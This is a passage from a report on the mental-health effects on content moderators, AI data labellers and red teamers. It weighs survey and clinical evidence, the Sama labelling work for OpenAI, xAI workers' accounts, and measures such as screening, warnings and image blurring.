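Legitimate interests therefore looks like a reasonable ground for a small programme in which trained staff read chats that went badly wrong, but a poor one for showing contractors a broad sample of private conversations to improve the chatbot's style. Yet the law fits the safety programme worse, because the chats with the strongest safety case for review are full of health information, for which legitimate interests is not enough. The Council's text wouldn't fix this, because it allows health data only when it turns up by accident, and a safety team would be looking for it deliberately.

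## What studies of content moderators show about psychological harm

Data protection law mostly concerns the people who appear in chats and footage, but reviewing that material may also harm the reviewers' health. Most research on this risk concerns content moderators, who have said for years that the work gives them nightmares and panic attacks. Several surveys have found high levels of distress among moderators, but it is much harder to establish how many are ill and how much of that illness the work causes.

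### What the terms mean

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric condition that can follow exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. People with PTSD have unwanted memories of the event, avoid anything that reminds them of it, feel persistently fearful, guilty or ashamed, and are constantly on edge. For a diagnosis, the symptoms must last more than a month and cause serious distress or interfere with daily life.

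A person can be diagnosed with posttraumatic stress disorder without having been present at the traumatic event. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024), a summary of the American diagnostic manual, lists repeated or extreme exposure to disturbing details of an event as one route to the diagnosis. Pictures and videos count only if the exposure is part of someone's work, so a content moderator who watches murder videos can qualify this way.

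Secondary traumatic stress is a set of trauma symptoms, much like those of PTSD, that come from repeated exposure to other people's suffering. A related term, vicarious trauma, also covers lasting changes in how someone sees the world, such as a new belief that most people can't be trusted. For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed moderators who had both kinds of problem. For some, being around children could trigger intrusive images of child abuse, and some had begun to avoid children.

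Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, growing detachment from a job and a sense of achieving less in it, which develops after long stress at work. The World Health Organization treats it as an occupational problem, not a medical condition. It can occur without exposure to disturbing material, for example in a call centre.

Moral injury is lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something the person believes is deeply wrong. The Alexa reviewers in Romania said they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere after they heard an apparent sexual assault. Being told this could cause moral injury even in someone who had coped with the recording itself. Moral injury isn't a psychiatric diagnosis, and the main surveys of moderators haven't measured it.

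### What a questionnaire can show

Most studies of moderators rely on questionnaires, which are cheap and can be anonymous. A common one, the CORE-10, asks ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and the risk of self-harm. Each answer scores 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 40. CORC, a British organisation that publishes guides to such questionnaires, classes scores up to 5 as healthy, 6 to 10 as low-level distress, 11 to 14 as mild distress and 15 or more as at least moderate distress. Researchers often use 13 as the cut-off for probable depression.

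A questionnaire score above a cut-off isn't enough for a diagnosis, because a clinician would also ask what happened to the person, how long the symptoms have lasted and whether something else explains them. ISTSS's *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5*, a page about a widely used 20-item questionnaire, gives a structured clinical interview as the usual standard for diagnosing PTSD. Health.mil's *Assessment for PTSD* (2024), guidance for US military clinicians, adds that the right cut-off can differ between groups.

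Many of the scales were also designed for other jobs. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, examined 143 papers that tested such scales on nurses, social workers and similar groups. Several scales include questions about clients, whom moderators don't have. One scale for vicarious trauma counts exposure to distressing material towards the score, so people with more exposure would score higher even if it hadn't harmed them. Two other scales measure changes in people's beliefs about safety and trust and would suit moderators with little revision, but Gonzalez and Matias found tests of them only in English. A large share of moderators work in countries where most people's first language isn't English.

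### One company's moderators

The best survey of a single workforce is Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). It covered an international company that serves the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded (80%). Most respondents were men, and 100 worked in Asia. On average, they were just under 30 and had been in the job for less than two years.

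On the CORE-10, 24.4% scored in the healthy range, 51.3% had low or mild distress, and 24.4% had moderate to severe distress. (The abstract gives the last figure as "over a quarter", which is slightly too high.) On a separate scale, 28.8% had low wellbeing.

The high response rate limits how far off these results could be for this company. The true figure would be about 20% if none of the 40 or so people who didn't answer had moderate to severe distress, and about 40% if all of them did.

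Whether 24.4% is high depends on the comparison group. The moderators' average score was 10.7, against 4.7 in a study of 535 adults from the general population. The gap is much smaller when the moderators are compared with students, who are closer to them in age. In one study, 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress.

A third of the moderators (54 people, or 33.75%) scored 13 or more on the CORE-10, the cut-off linked to depression, but far fewer may have had depression. The cut-off picks up about 92% of people who have depression, but also about 28% of people who don't. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 had depression, 92 of them would reach the cut-off, along with 252 of the other 900. That makes 344 people, or 34%, almost exactly what Spence and DeMarco found, so their result is compatible with only about one moderator in ten having depression. If the false-alarm rate in this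 workforce were 10%, the same result would imply nearly three in ten. Only clinical interviews could narrow that range.

#### Daily exposure

Spence and DeMarco also tested whether more exposure went with more severe symptoms (a dose-response relation). The 46 moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 higher than those who saw it less often. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general wellbeing was not significantly lower.

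In those figures, distress appears to jump with daily exposure rather than rise steadily as exposure becomes more frequent. People exposed weekly or monthly had almost the same distress as those exposed less often. Even in the daily group, 16 of the 46 people scored 10 or less, compared with about two-thirds of everyone else.

The moderators themselves judged how often content distressed them. A moderator who is already anxious or depressed may find more of it distressing, and so report daily exposure when a colleague reviewing the same queue reports monthly exposure. Researchers could avoid this problem by using records of what each person reviewed, which the company presumably has.

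#### Wellbeing services and confidentiality

About two-thirds of the moderators had used the company's wellbeing services. Those who had used them showed slightly fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who hadn't, but the two groups did not differ in distress or wellbeing. The services may still relieve distress, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek help. If counselling brought them back to the average, they would look the same as colleagues who never needed it.

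Moderators viewed the services more favorably than one might expect from the symptom scores. About 61% said the services made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought their mental health had improved.

Nearly a third of the moderators had at least some concern about whether the counselling services were confidential. They had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing than the others, whether or not they used the services. Perhaps people who don't trust a counsellor hold back and get less help, though that wouldn't explain the pattern among those who never went. Or people with serious symptoms may have more to fear if their employer finds out. In either case, a company that relies on its counsellors to find out who is struggling will probably miss some of those who most need help.

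### The earlier anonymous survey

Spence and DeMarco repeated an earlier survey by their research group, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, which had found more distress. In that survey, 34.6% of moderators had moderate to severe distress, 47.6% scored 13 or more, and 6.9% were in the healthy range. The share with low wellbeing was 27.4%, almost the same as in the later study.

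For the earlier survey, the researchers recruited people through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation and ignored it. Those who felt harmed by their work had more reason to respond, which could explain some of the difference between the two surveys. But the earlier participants were also older, more of them were women, most worked in Europe, and they had been moderators for more than four years on average. Any of these differences could matter too.

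The earlier survey also found more distress and secondary trauma among people with daily exposure. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks.

The researchers concluded that good working conditions protect people from the effects of the content. They may be right, but there are other explanations. Teams with the worst material may also have the strictest quotas, so the quotas could be causing some of the harm. Distress can also make people feel guilty about breaks and withdraw from colleagues, and the statistical adjustment would then remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

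### The medical assessments in Kenya

The most alarming figures come from former Facebook moderators in Nairobi who had worked for Sama and were suing Sama and Meta. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of them. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024, according to the CNN report *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). Some later articles misdate the findings.

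Kanyanya classed 81% of the 144 moderators as having severe PTSD. He said they had seen murders, suicides, sexual violence and child abuse every day, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. Sama did not respond to CNN's request for comment. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said many were still in "a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

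These assessments have a clear advantage over the surveys because a psychiatrist examined the moderators. But he did so for one side in a lawsuit, and the people he saw had a financial interest in the result. Even if no one lied, people who sue over psychological harm are much more likely to have suffered it than colleagues who don't, and a doctor who knows what a case is about may interpret ambiguous symptoms in the claimant's favour. By the time of the assessments, the moderators had also lost their jobs and spent months in a legal dispute, both of which can make people ill.

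Selection alone can't explain the result, though. Of the 185 claimants in the case, 144 volunteered for an assessment, and Kanyanya diagnosed about 117 of them with severe PTSD. That is 63% of all the claimants, even if none of the other 41 had it. If 400 people had done the job and nobody outside the 117 had severe PTSD, the rate would still be 29%, several times higher than in any general population. To reach an ordinary rate, most of the diagnoses would have to be wrong, or most of the illness would have to come from something other than the work. An independent assessment of the same people would help to settle whether the diagnoses were right.

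### A study with clinical interviews

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) added much of what the other studies lacked: clinical interviews, a comparison group and a follow-up after three months. Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the researchers, had no role in its design or analysis.

An initial survey covered 166 moderators, recruited mainly from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of these, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. Spence's group used different questionnaires, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with these.

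The researchers then recruited 45 people around Seattle. Nineteen were moderators, and 26 did data labelling or technical support and didn't expect to see anything distressing. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Five of the 19 moderators (26.3%) scored above the PTSD cut-off, almost the same share as in the international survey. But when trained interviewers assessed all 19, they diagnosed only one with current PTSD.

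If the same ratio held in the international survey, about 5% of those moderators would have PTSD, not 26%. Nineteen people are far too few to establish that ratio, but the gap is a good reason not to describe a questionnaire result as a rate of illness. A rate of diagnosed illness can also understate harm, since a person can fall short of a diagnosis and still sleep badly for months.

#### How the two groups compared

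| Measure | Moderators (19) | Labelling and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD questionnaire cut-off | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD at interview | 1 person | nobody |
| Above the depression questionnaire cut-off | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder at interview | 3 people | nobody |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 10.5% | 38.5% |

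The differences on the PTSD and depression questionnaires were small enough to be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues put more weight on the interviews, and reported that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. But that figure is based on three people, and the difference was no longer significant three months later.

The two groups differed most in how severe interviewers judged their PTSD symptoms to be. Moderators averaged about 5 points out of 80, and the comparison group averaged 0.04. Much of this gap probably comes from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people whose experiences met the definition of trauma. All 19 moderators had such experiences through their work, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did. That person scored 1, and the group's average of 0.04 is consistent with counting the other 25 as zero.

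The comparison may also understate the harm, because customer support can be stressful and some people in the comparison group may have been unusually distressed. And since these labellers didn't expect disturbing material, we can infer little from their results about annotators who outline wounds in crime-scene photographs.

#### Hours and other predictors

Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and how many hours a day people spent on distressing content. This result and Spence and DeMarco's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Most of the moderators in Gauthier's samples saw such content for a few hours every working day, often two or three, perhaps because their employers limited it. Spence and DeMarco compared daily exposure with occasional exposure. Going from once a month to every day could matter a good deal even if going from two hours a day to three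 matters little. Neither study shows what happens to someone who views such content for eight hours a day.

Negative thoughts about oneself and the future were the strongest predictor of symptoms, including symptoms three months later. This is less informative than it sounds because the questionnaire asks how often people have thoughts such as "I'm a loser", which are themselves close to being symptoms of depression. People who dealt with stress by avoiding it also did worse, as they had in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Moderators who thought less of their workplace's culture were more depressed, though depression may also make people think less of their workplace.

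### Whether the work causes the harm

To show that moderation causes illness, researchers would need to assess people before they start, follow them for years, including those who leave, and compare them with similar people in other jobs. None of these studies did all of that. Gauthier and colleagues had a comparison group but assessed the moderators only after they had started the job.

These findings don't show how much of the distress predated the job. In the Seattle sample, 11 of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 other participants. Some of those episodes may have happened before the job, and people with a history of depression may be more likely to become ill again in any stressful work. Earlier trauma could have a similar effect. For example, a moderator who grew up during a war may react far more strongly to a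 video of an execution than a colleague who didn't. The employer would still bear some responsibility in that case, because the video could be what made the person ill.

Missing the people who quit creates an error in the opposite direction. Suppose that 100 people start as moderators and 30 become seriously distressed. Half of those 30 leave within a year, as do a tenth of the others. A survey of the 78 who remain would find 15 distressed people, or 19%, and miss the 15 who had left. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up of TaskUs moderators, may have this problem. Only 131 of its 311 participants had data at the last of three time points, and the researchers couldn't establish why the others didn't.

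Half of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Their employer had a wellbeing service designed for moderators, and nearly half of its moderators saw distressing content less than once a month, so it may have been one of the better places to do this work.

The evidence that moderation can cause serious illness in some people is strong, partly because their symptoms relate to the material they reviewed. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, described a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history. After five years as a moderator, she had daily panic attacks and intrusive images of what she had seen, including sexual assaults and child abuse. She avoided her son and was terrified for his safety. Treatment helped only partly.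 A single case doesn't show how common this is, but her symptoms are hard to explain as a general tendency to anxiety, and other moderators have described similar ones in interviews.

Moderators as a group also seem to be more distressed than the general population. Surveys that recruited participants in quite different ways found this, although the gap is smaller when moderators are compared with students or other technology workers. Both surveys by Spence's group found a link between distress and daily exposure, so the link is probably real, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the content from the effect of working conditions.

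None of the studies gives a reliable rate of PTSD among moderators. The 81% figure from Nairobi comes from 144 people who were suing over some of the worst content on Facebook, and the one diagnosis in 19 from Seattle comes from a small group, most of whom earned at least $90,000 a year.

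## Psychological harm in labeling, rating and testing AI systems

Researchers know much less about the health of people who label, rate and test AI systems than about that of content moderators. Some of these jobs closely resemble moderation, such as that of the Kenyan annotator who outlined wounds in crime-scene images. But a contractor who checks ChatGPT's answers for emojis will mostly read about ordinary parts of strangers' lives, such as their dinners and marriages.

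How far the findings on moderators apply to a job probably depends on what the worker sees, how often they see it, whether they must imagine or write harmful material themselves, and whether they have colleagues and counsellors to turn to.

### How AI work compares with moderation

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, collected information on all four. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22, recruited through contacts, referrals, and technology companies and vendors that passed on the invitation. Of those surveyed, 51 moderated content, 36 labelled data and nine were red teamers, with 25 doing more than one of these jobs.

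The groups saw fairly similar material. About nine in ten moderators and annotators reviewed text, but more moderators (82%) than annotators (56%) reviewed images. Eight of the nine red teamers dealt with hate speech and with self-harm. Moderators elsewhere see material at least as bad. Of the 166 moderators in the international survey by Gauthier and colleagues, 90% had moderated sexually explicit content and about two-thirds had moderated content involving terrorism or child abuse.

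Exposure time differed more. Most of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed (61%) spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such content, while the median red teamer spent 15 hours a week, an hour and a half at a time. Many red teamers probably still see distressing content every day, and Spence and DeMarco found more distress among moderators who did.

Unlike moderators, red teamers also have to invent harmful material. Annotators who label text are in between, because they may have to picture a scene to classify it.

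All survey respondents had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72% had used it, though only five of the nine red teamers had. But nearly all respondents worked full time, as employees or contractors. A freelancer who rates chats at home has no colleagues nearby, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from telling a friend what upset her. The Communications Workers of America lists mental health protections among the benefits that American data workers lack.

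### Symptoms among annotators

Few surveys have asked annotators about symptoms. Zhang and colleagues asked about sleep, nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts. On average, respondents rated their sleep 3.5 out of 5, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, with an average of 2.6 on a seven-point scale.

An average can hide a minority who are doing badly. One person could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved gore or crimes against children. Another described the job as "scarring [their] brain for money".

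People who spent longer on the content without a break slept worse, but the link was modest (a correlation of 0.43, accounting for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality). It isn't clear that the content caused the poor sleep, since long shifts can disrupt anyone's sleep.

These figures cover all 67 participants. Only 11 of them did nothing but labelling, which is too few to calculate a useful rate of illness even if their answers had been reported separately. Companies helped recruit the participants, so the survey probably missed people who had quit or worked for less careful employers. The annotators in Gauthier and colleagues' Seattle study didn't expect to see anything distressing, so neither study shows how common trauma symptoms are among people who label violent or sexual material.

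### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The best-known account of harm to annotators concerns work that began in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. To train a filter that could recognise such text, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, the outsourcing firm that later labelled footage from Meta's glasses. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, that some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a filter it built into ChatGPT and to removing toxic text from training data.

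About three dozen people did the labelling, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of them told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and that passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said they had to label 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. If passages averaged 300 words, which is a guess, 200 of them would total 60,000 words a shift.

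The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Perrigo, who had seen payslips. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

#### What the workers said it did to them

One man said he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality committed in front of a child. "That was torture," he told Perrigo. All four workers interviewed for the article said the job had scarred them mentally.

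We can't estimate a rate of harm from four people out of about 36, and the article mentions no clinical assessment of any of them. But recurring visions after reading a passage resemble the intrusive images that moderators describe after watching videos, so the case is a good reason not to assume that text is safe.

The workers and Sama disagreed about counselling. All four workers said the sessions were unhelpful and rare, because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called this incorrect and said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Sessions could have been rare even if therapists were always available, because workers who left their desks to attend could miss their targets.

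OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit content and let workers opt out without penalty. But workers who labelled the explicit material received a monthly bonus of about $70 on top of a basic salary of $170. Anyone who moved to milder work would presumably have lost that bonus, a penalty of nearly 30% of their pay before commission.

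#### How the work ended

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, about 56 cents each. A billing document showed that some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to the instructions after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and hadn't opened them, and blamed a miscommunication.

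Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Its staff told Perrigo that managers had given them another reason, a TIME article that month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the text annotators moved to other projects and lost the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One annotator recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would give up text labelling and content moderation to concentrate on images and video. Its staff still encountered disturbing material later, in the clips from Meta's glasses.

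The OpenAI project is now about five years old, so its pay and workload may not be typical of such work today. Outsiders struggle to find out what is typical, partly because AI companies often don't name their vendors. But people do still review explicit material for AI companies. In September 2026, for example, The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images* described contractors who judge which sexualised picture of the comic-book character She-Hulk best fits a user's prompt. That work sounds unpleasant, but far less so than reading the passages OpenAI sent to Nairobi.

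### Sexual material at xAI

Workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have described work much closer to content moderation. In 2025, twelve current and former workers told Business Insider that they regularly encountered sexually explicit material, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* reports that one had quit because there was so much upsetting material. Another said, "It actually made me sick", and was shocked by how many people were looking for such material.

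A policy change seems to explain part of this. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI at first advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that its chatbot Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. In spring 2025 the company asked the team that trains Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with such content. By that summer, a worker on the image generator had heard that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine. Other staff listened to users' sexual conversations with Grok, some of which took place in Tesla cars. The audio team sometimes trained the model on depictions of sexual violence.

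These workers saw and heard material similar to what moderators deal with, but for a different purpose. A moderator who removes a video at least stops other people from seeing it, whereas some of xAI's staff labelled sexual conversations so that Grok would get better at having them. The risk of moral injury might be higher than in moderation for workers who thought this was wrong, but nobody has measured it. It is also unclear from the accounts how many people became ill, since feeling sick at something revolting is a normal reaction.

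Musk and xAI did not respond to detailed questions from Siddiqui and colleagues. When Fortune (2026) asked xAI about Grok's sexualised images, it received an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk's social network X said it removes child sexual abuse material and permanently suspends the accounts involved. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

Those statements concern what users make with Grok and don't mention the staff who review it. The nearest thing to a company position on staff is the waiver, in which xAI acknowledged that the content could be traumatising and cause psychological stress. In an undated job advertisement, *Senior Analyst*, xAI also sought specialists with proven expertise in identifying child sexual exploitation, whose duties would include labelling. People who chose that field may cope better than people who joined to shape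 a chatbot's tone, but nothing in the workers' accounts suggests that only specialists saw the material.

### Red teamers who play the abuser

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that having to invent harmful material can cause a distinct kind of harm. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may study how white supremacists talk, pose as one and keep changing the request until the model complies. The tester then documents the result and starts again. Besides being upset by what the model wrote, testers may think worse of themselves for getting the model to write it.

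The argument that red teaming can harm the people who do it rests mostly on analogies. American veterans who killed someone in war have more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjust for exposure to violence, so taking part seems to do harm beyond that of witnessing. Red teamers don't hurt anyone, but people can react to an imaginary victim as if she were real. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed signs of stress although they knew she didn't exist, but less stress when she communicated only by text. Some actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas.

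These comparisons make the harm plausible, but they don't show how large or common it is. Feeling stressed while giving a pretend shock is very different from being unwell months later. A red teamer also has less reason than a soldier to feel guilty, because there is no victim and a successful attack helps the developer fix the model.

#### How much of this anyone has measured

Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. Their direct evidence on red teamers comes mainly from a study by Zhang and colleagues, whose participants included nine red teamers in the survey and seven in the interviews, and from a Boston Globe opinion article by two people who had done red teaming. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research was a member of both research teams.

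Zhang and colleagues reported that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. This finding is based on participants' accounts, not a statistical test. One interviewee described having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there use language.

Pendse and colleagues sometimes claim more than their sources support. They list nightmares and symptoms of PTSD among the problems red teamers report, but nightmares were rare on average in the survey, and its symptom averages combine red teamers with other respondents. They also write that 93.1% of moderators in the earlier anonymous survey by Spence's group had moderate to severe distress. The correct figure is 34.6%, and 93.1% is the share who scored anywhere above the healthy range.

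There is also some evidence against psychological harm. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the red teamers Anthropic studied for a 2022 paper felt positive about the work. Although an employer's study of its own testers is not ideal evidence, Anthropic did measure their well-being.

The strongest evidence that writing prompts causes a distinct harm is a red teamer's comment to Zhang and colleagues. This person liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". The model's answers would be just as unpleasant whoever wrote the prompts, so the relief must have come from not being the author. Researchers could test this by having some red teamers write prompts and others run the same prompts, then comparing how the two groups feel over the following months.

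Long-term effects may be hard to study for now because many red teamers are new to the job. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, recruited through social networks and referrals. All had handled harmful AI-generated content. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Pendse and colleagues warn that automating routine attacks could leave people with the more extreme material that software can't come up with.

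#### Writing harmful prompts in company

People can also write harmful prompts in groups and in short sessions. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed Tattle, an Indian organisation that set out to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes for testing models. Tattle brought together 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, for six 90-minute online workshops, where they worked in small groups and built on one another's ideas.

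Many of the contributors belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them, so the abuse they had to imagine may have been painfully familiar. But nine hours in total is much less than 15 hours a week, and when a group writes a prompt together, nobody has to feel that it came from their imagination alone. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied how to pay the contributors fairly and give them a say over the data, and their published methods include no measure of symptoms. A freelancer who gets a similar assignment through a platform may spend far longer on it and have nobody to talk to about what they have written.

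## Whether protective measures for reviewers work

Tattle's contributors had one another for support, but most reviewers rely on the protection an employer, platform or client gives them. Companies can screen and warn people before the work starts, alter the material, limit how much each person sees, or offer training and counselling. Researchers have tested few of these measures well. The most careful experiments found no benefit from blurring images or removing their colour, which are among the easiest measures to introduce.

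### Screening applicants

Screening is meant to select people who are less likely to be harmed by disturbing material. Torralba, Savio and colleagues (2023), in *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose at TaskUs and tried it on 4,839 applicants for moderation jobs, nearly all in the Philippines. Applicants rated statements such as "Difficulties do not discourage me".

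The scores agreed fairly well with scores on existing questionnaires. For example, applicants who tended to dwell on upsetting things also scored high on a worry scale (a correlation of 0.66). But none of the applicants had started the job, so the study couldn't show whether those with good scores would stay healthier. Torralba and colleagues wrote that researchers need to establish this before anyone uses the questionnaire in hiring. Two years later, Savio and colleagues reported that TaskUs uses a screener in hiring all its moderators, and cited the 2023 paper. TaskUs may have done such a study by then, but the later paper doesn't cite one.

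Applicants in the 2023 research knew that their answers wouldn't affect their chances. Someone who needs the job has a reason to say that difficulties don't discourage them.

Even with honest answers, a fairly accurate test would turn away many people who would have coped. Say 100 of 1,000 applicants would become ill in the job, and the test flags 70 of them along with a fifth of the others. The company would reject 250 people, 180 of whom would have been fine. The rate of illness among the 750 it hired would be 4% instead of 10%, but the 30 who would still become ill would need other protection.

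### Warnings and the worker's consent

Warnings are supposed to let people decide for themselves. A reviewer can give informed consent only if she knows what kind of material she will see, how graphic it is, how much of it there will be, how it might affect her, and what happens to her pay if she stops. She must also be able to refuse without a penalty, or her consent isn't free.

On crowdwork platforms, where clients post short jobs for freelancers, the person who designs a task often decides what to tell workers about it. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, nearly all in the United States, about jobs involving material such as hate speech and violence. Some thought an accurate description of the task was warning enough. Others relied on keywords such as "toxicity" or mentioned vaguely that some material might be sensitive. A few said the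 task included hate speech or warned that it could cause fear and depression.

Designers also guessed how much workers could stand. One assumed crowdworkers were used to such content because they weren't "getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another recalled a worker saying a task had given him PTSD. One platform offered its feedback form only to people who finished, so the designer heard nothing from workers who quit because the content upset them. Company rules didn't necessarily help, since one designer said there would be "no consequences" for failing to inform workers.

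Many designers worried that a clear warning would put people off or influence their answers. For example, warning people about bias before they check job advertisements for it may lead them to see more of it. Other designers thought that warnings improved the data, and one had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. These are the designers' impressions, and Qian and colleagues point out that little research shows that warnings make data worse.

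#### What workers wanted

For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues held individual design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform representatives. Participants described tasks they had done or run, then commented on mock-ups of warnings and filters. The group was small and many joined through referrals, so the sessions can help identify problems but not estimate how common they are.

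One worker found part of a task "way too sensitive" but finished it because there was no way to skip that part. Another did not realise they never wanted to see people being injured until a task showed a violent fight. One task designer misunderstood "sensitive" to mean private information about workers.

A platform could let workers filter out such tasks altogether. Some workers feared they would then have too little work. One task designer expected most workers to turn the filter on, which could leave too few people for the study. If so, these tasks depend partly on workers who would rather not see them.

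Neither study measured whether warnings reduce distress. Qian and colleagues cite research on social media suggesting that some warnings make people more anxious beforehand, especially people with past trauma. That anxiety may be justified if the worker can then decline the task, but if she can't, the warning may only give her more time to dread it.

#### When refusal is free

Losing the pay for a task does not by itself make refusal unfree. Anyone who turns down a job loses the pay for it, so by that standard nobody could consent to paid work. A better test is whether refusing leaves the worker worse off than if the company had never offered her the task.

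A reviewer who reads the warning, declines the task and moves on to others is no worse off. But if she starts the task and stops halfway because she can't bear the content, she can lose the pay for time she has already worked. One designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* told workers that leaving early wouldn't count against them, but anyone who did so forfeited their pay.

Partial payment would solve most of this problem. Several workers in the design sessions asked for it, and one task designer thought it reasonable because unfinished work was still useful. A platform executive suggested letting workers who refuse a harmful question answer five extra harmless ones for the same money.

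The test is too lenient for people with few alternatives. A woman who needs $40 for rent by Friday and can find only tasks with violent content can hardly treat the offer as optional. The offer doesn't make her worse off, and withdrawing it wouldn't help her pay the rent, so her agreement still counts for something. But it is a poor reason to leave out other protections, because she would have agreed to almost any conditions.

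One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour for such tasks, and several suggested $30 to $50. A task designer feared that higher pay would draw in people who are sensitive to the content "without even looking back", and another proposed not advertising the higher rate. Concealing the rate might deter a few people who would regret the work, but it would also withhold information that everyone else needs to decide.

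The bonus that Sama paid for labelling explicit text is a harder case. A worker who declined it at the start would have been no worse off. A few months later, when he had taken on rent and school fees that depended on the higher wage, moving to milder work would have meant a pay cut he could hardly absorb. He also couldn't have known how months of reading explicit text would affect him until he had done some of it. A company could make it easier to leave by continuing the bonus for a month or two after someone asks to move.

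### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them without colour. Hiding wounds or the red of blood is meant to make an image less upsetting while leaving enough detail to judge it.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images in a live review operation while working at Google. Moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then spent two weeks with either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people). According to the summary in Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, greyscale raised the moderators' positive feelings and blur lowered them. Moderators said blur was frustrating to work with. The trial found no change in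 negative feelings with either method, but it was probably too small to detect a modest effect.

The trial's great advantage is that it studied real moderators doing their jobs. But they all saw the ordinary images first and could tell when the format changed, so their better mood with greyscale could have come from novelty or from expecting it to help.

#### Two simulations

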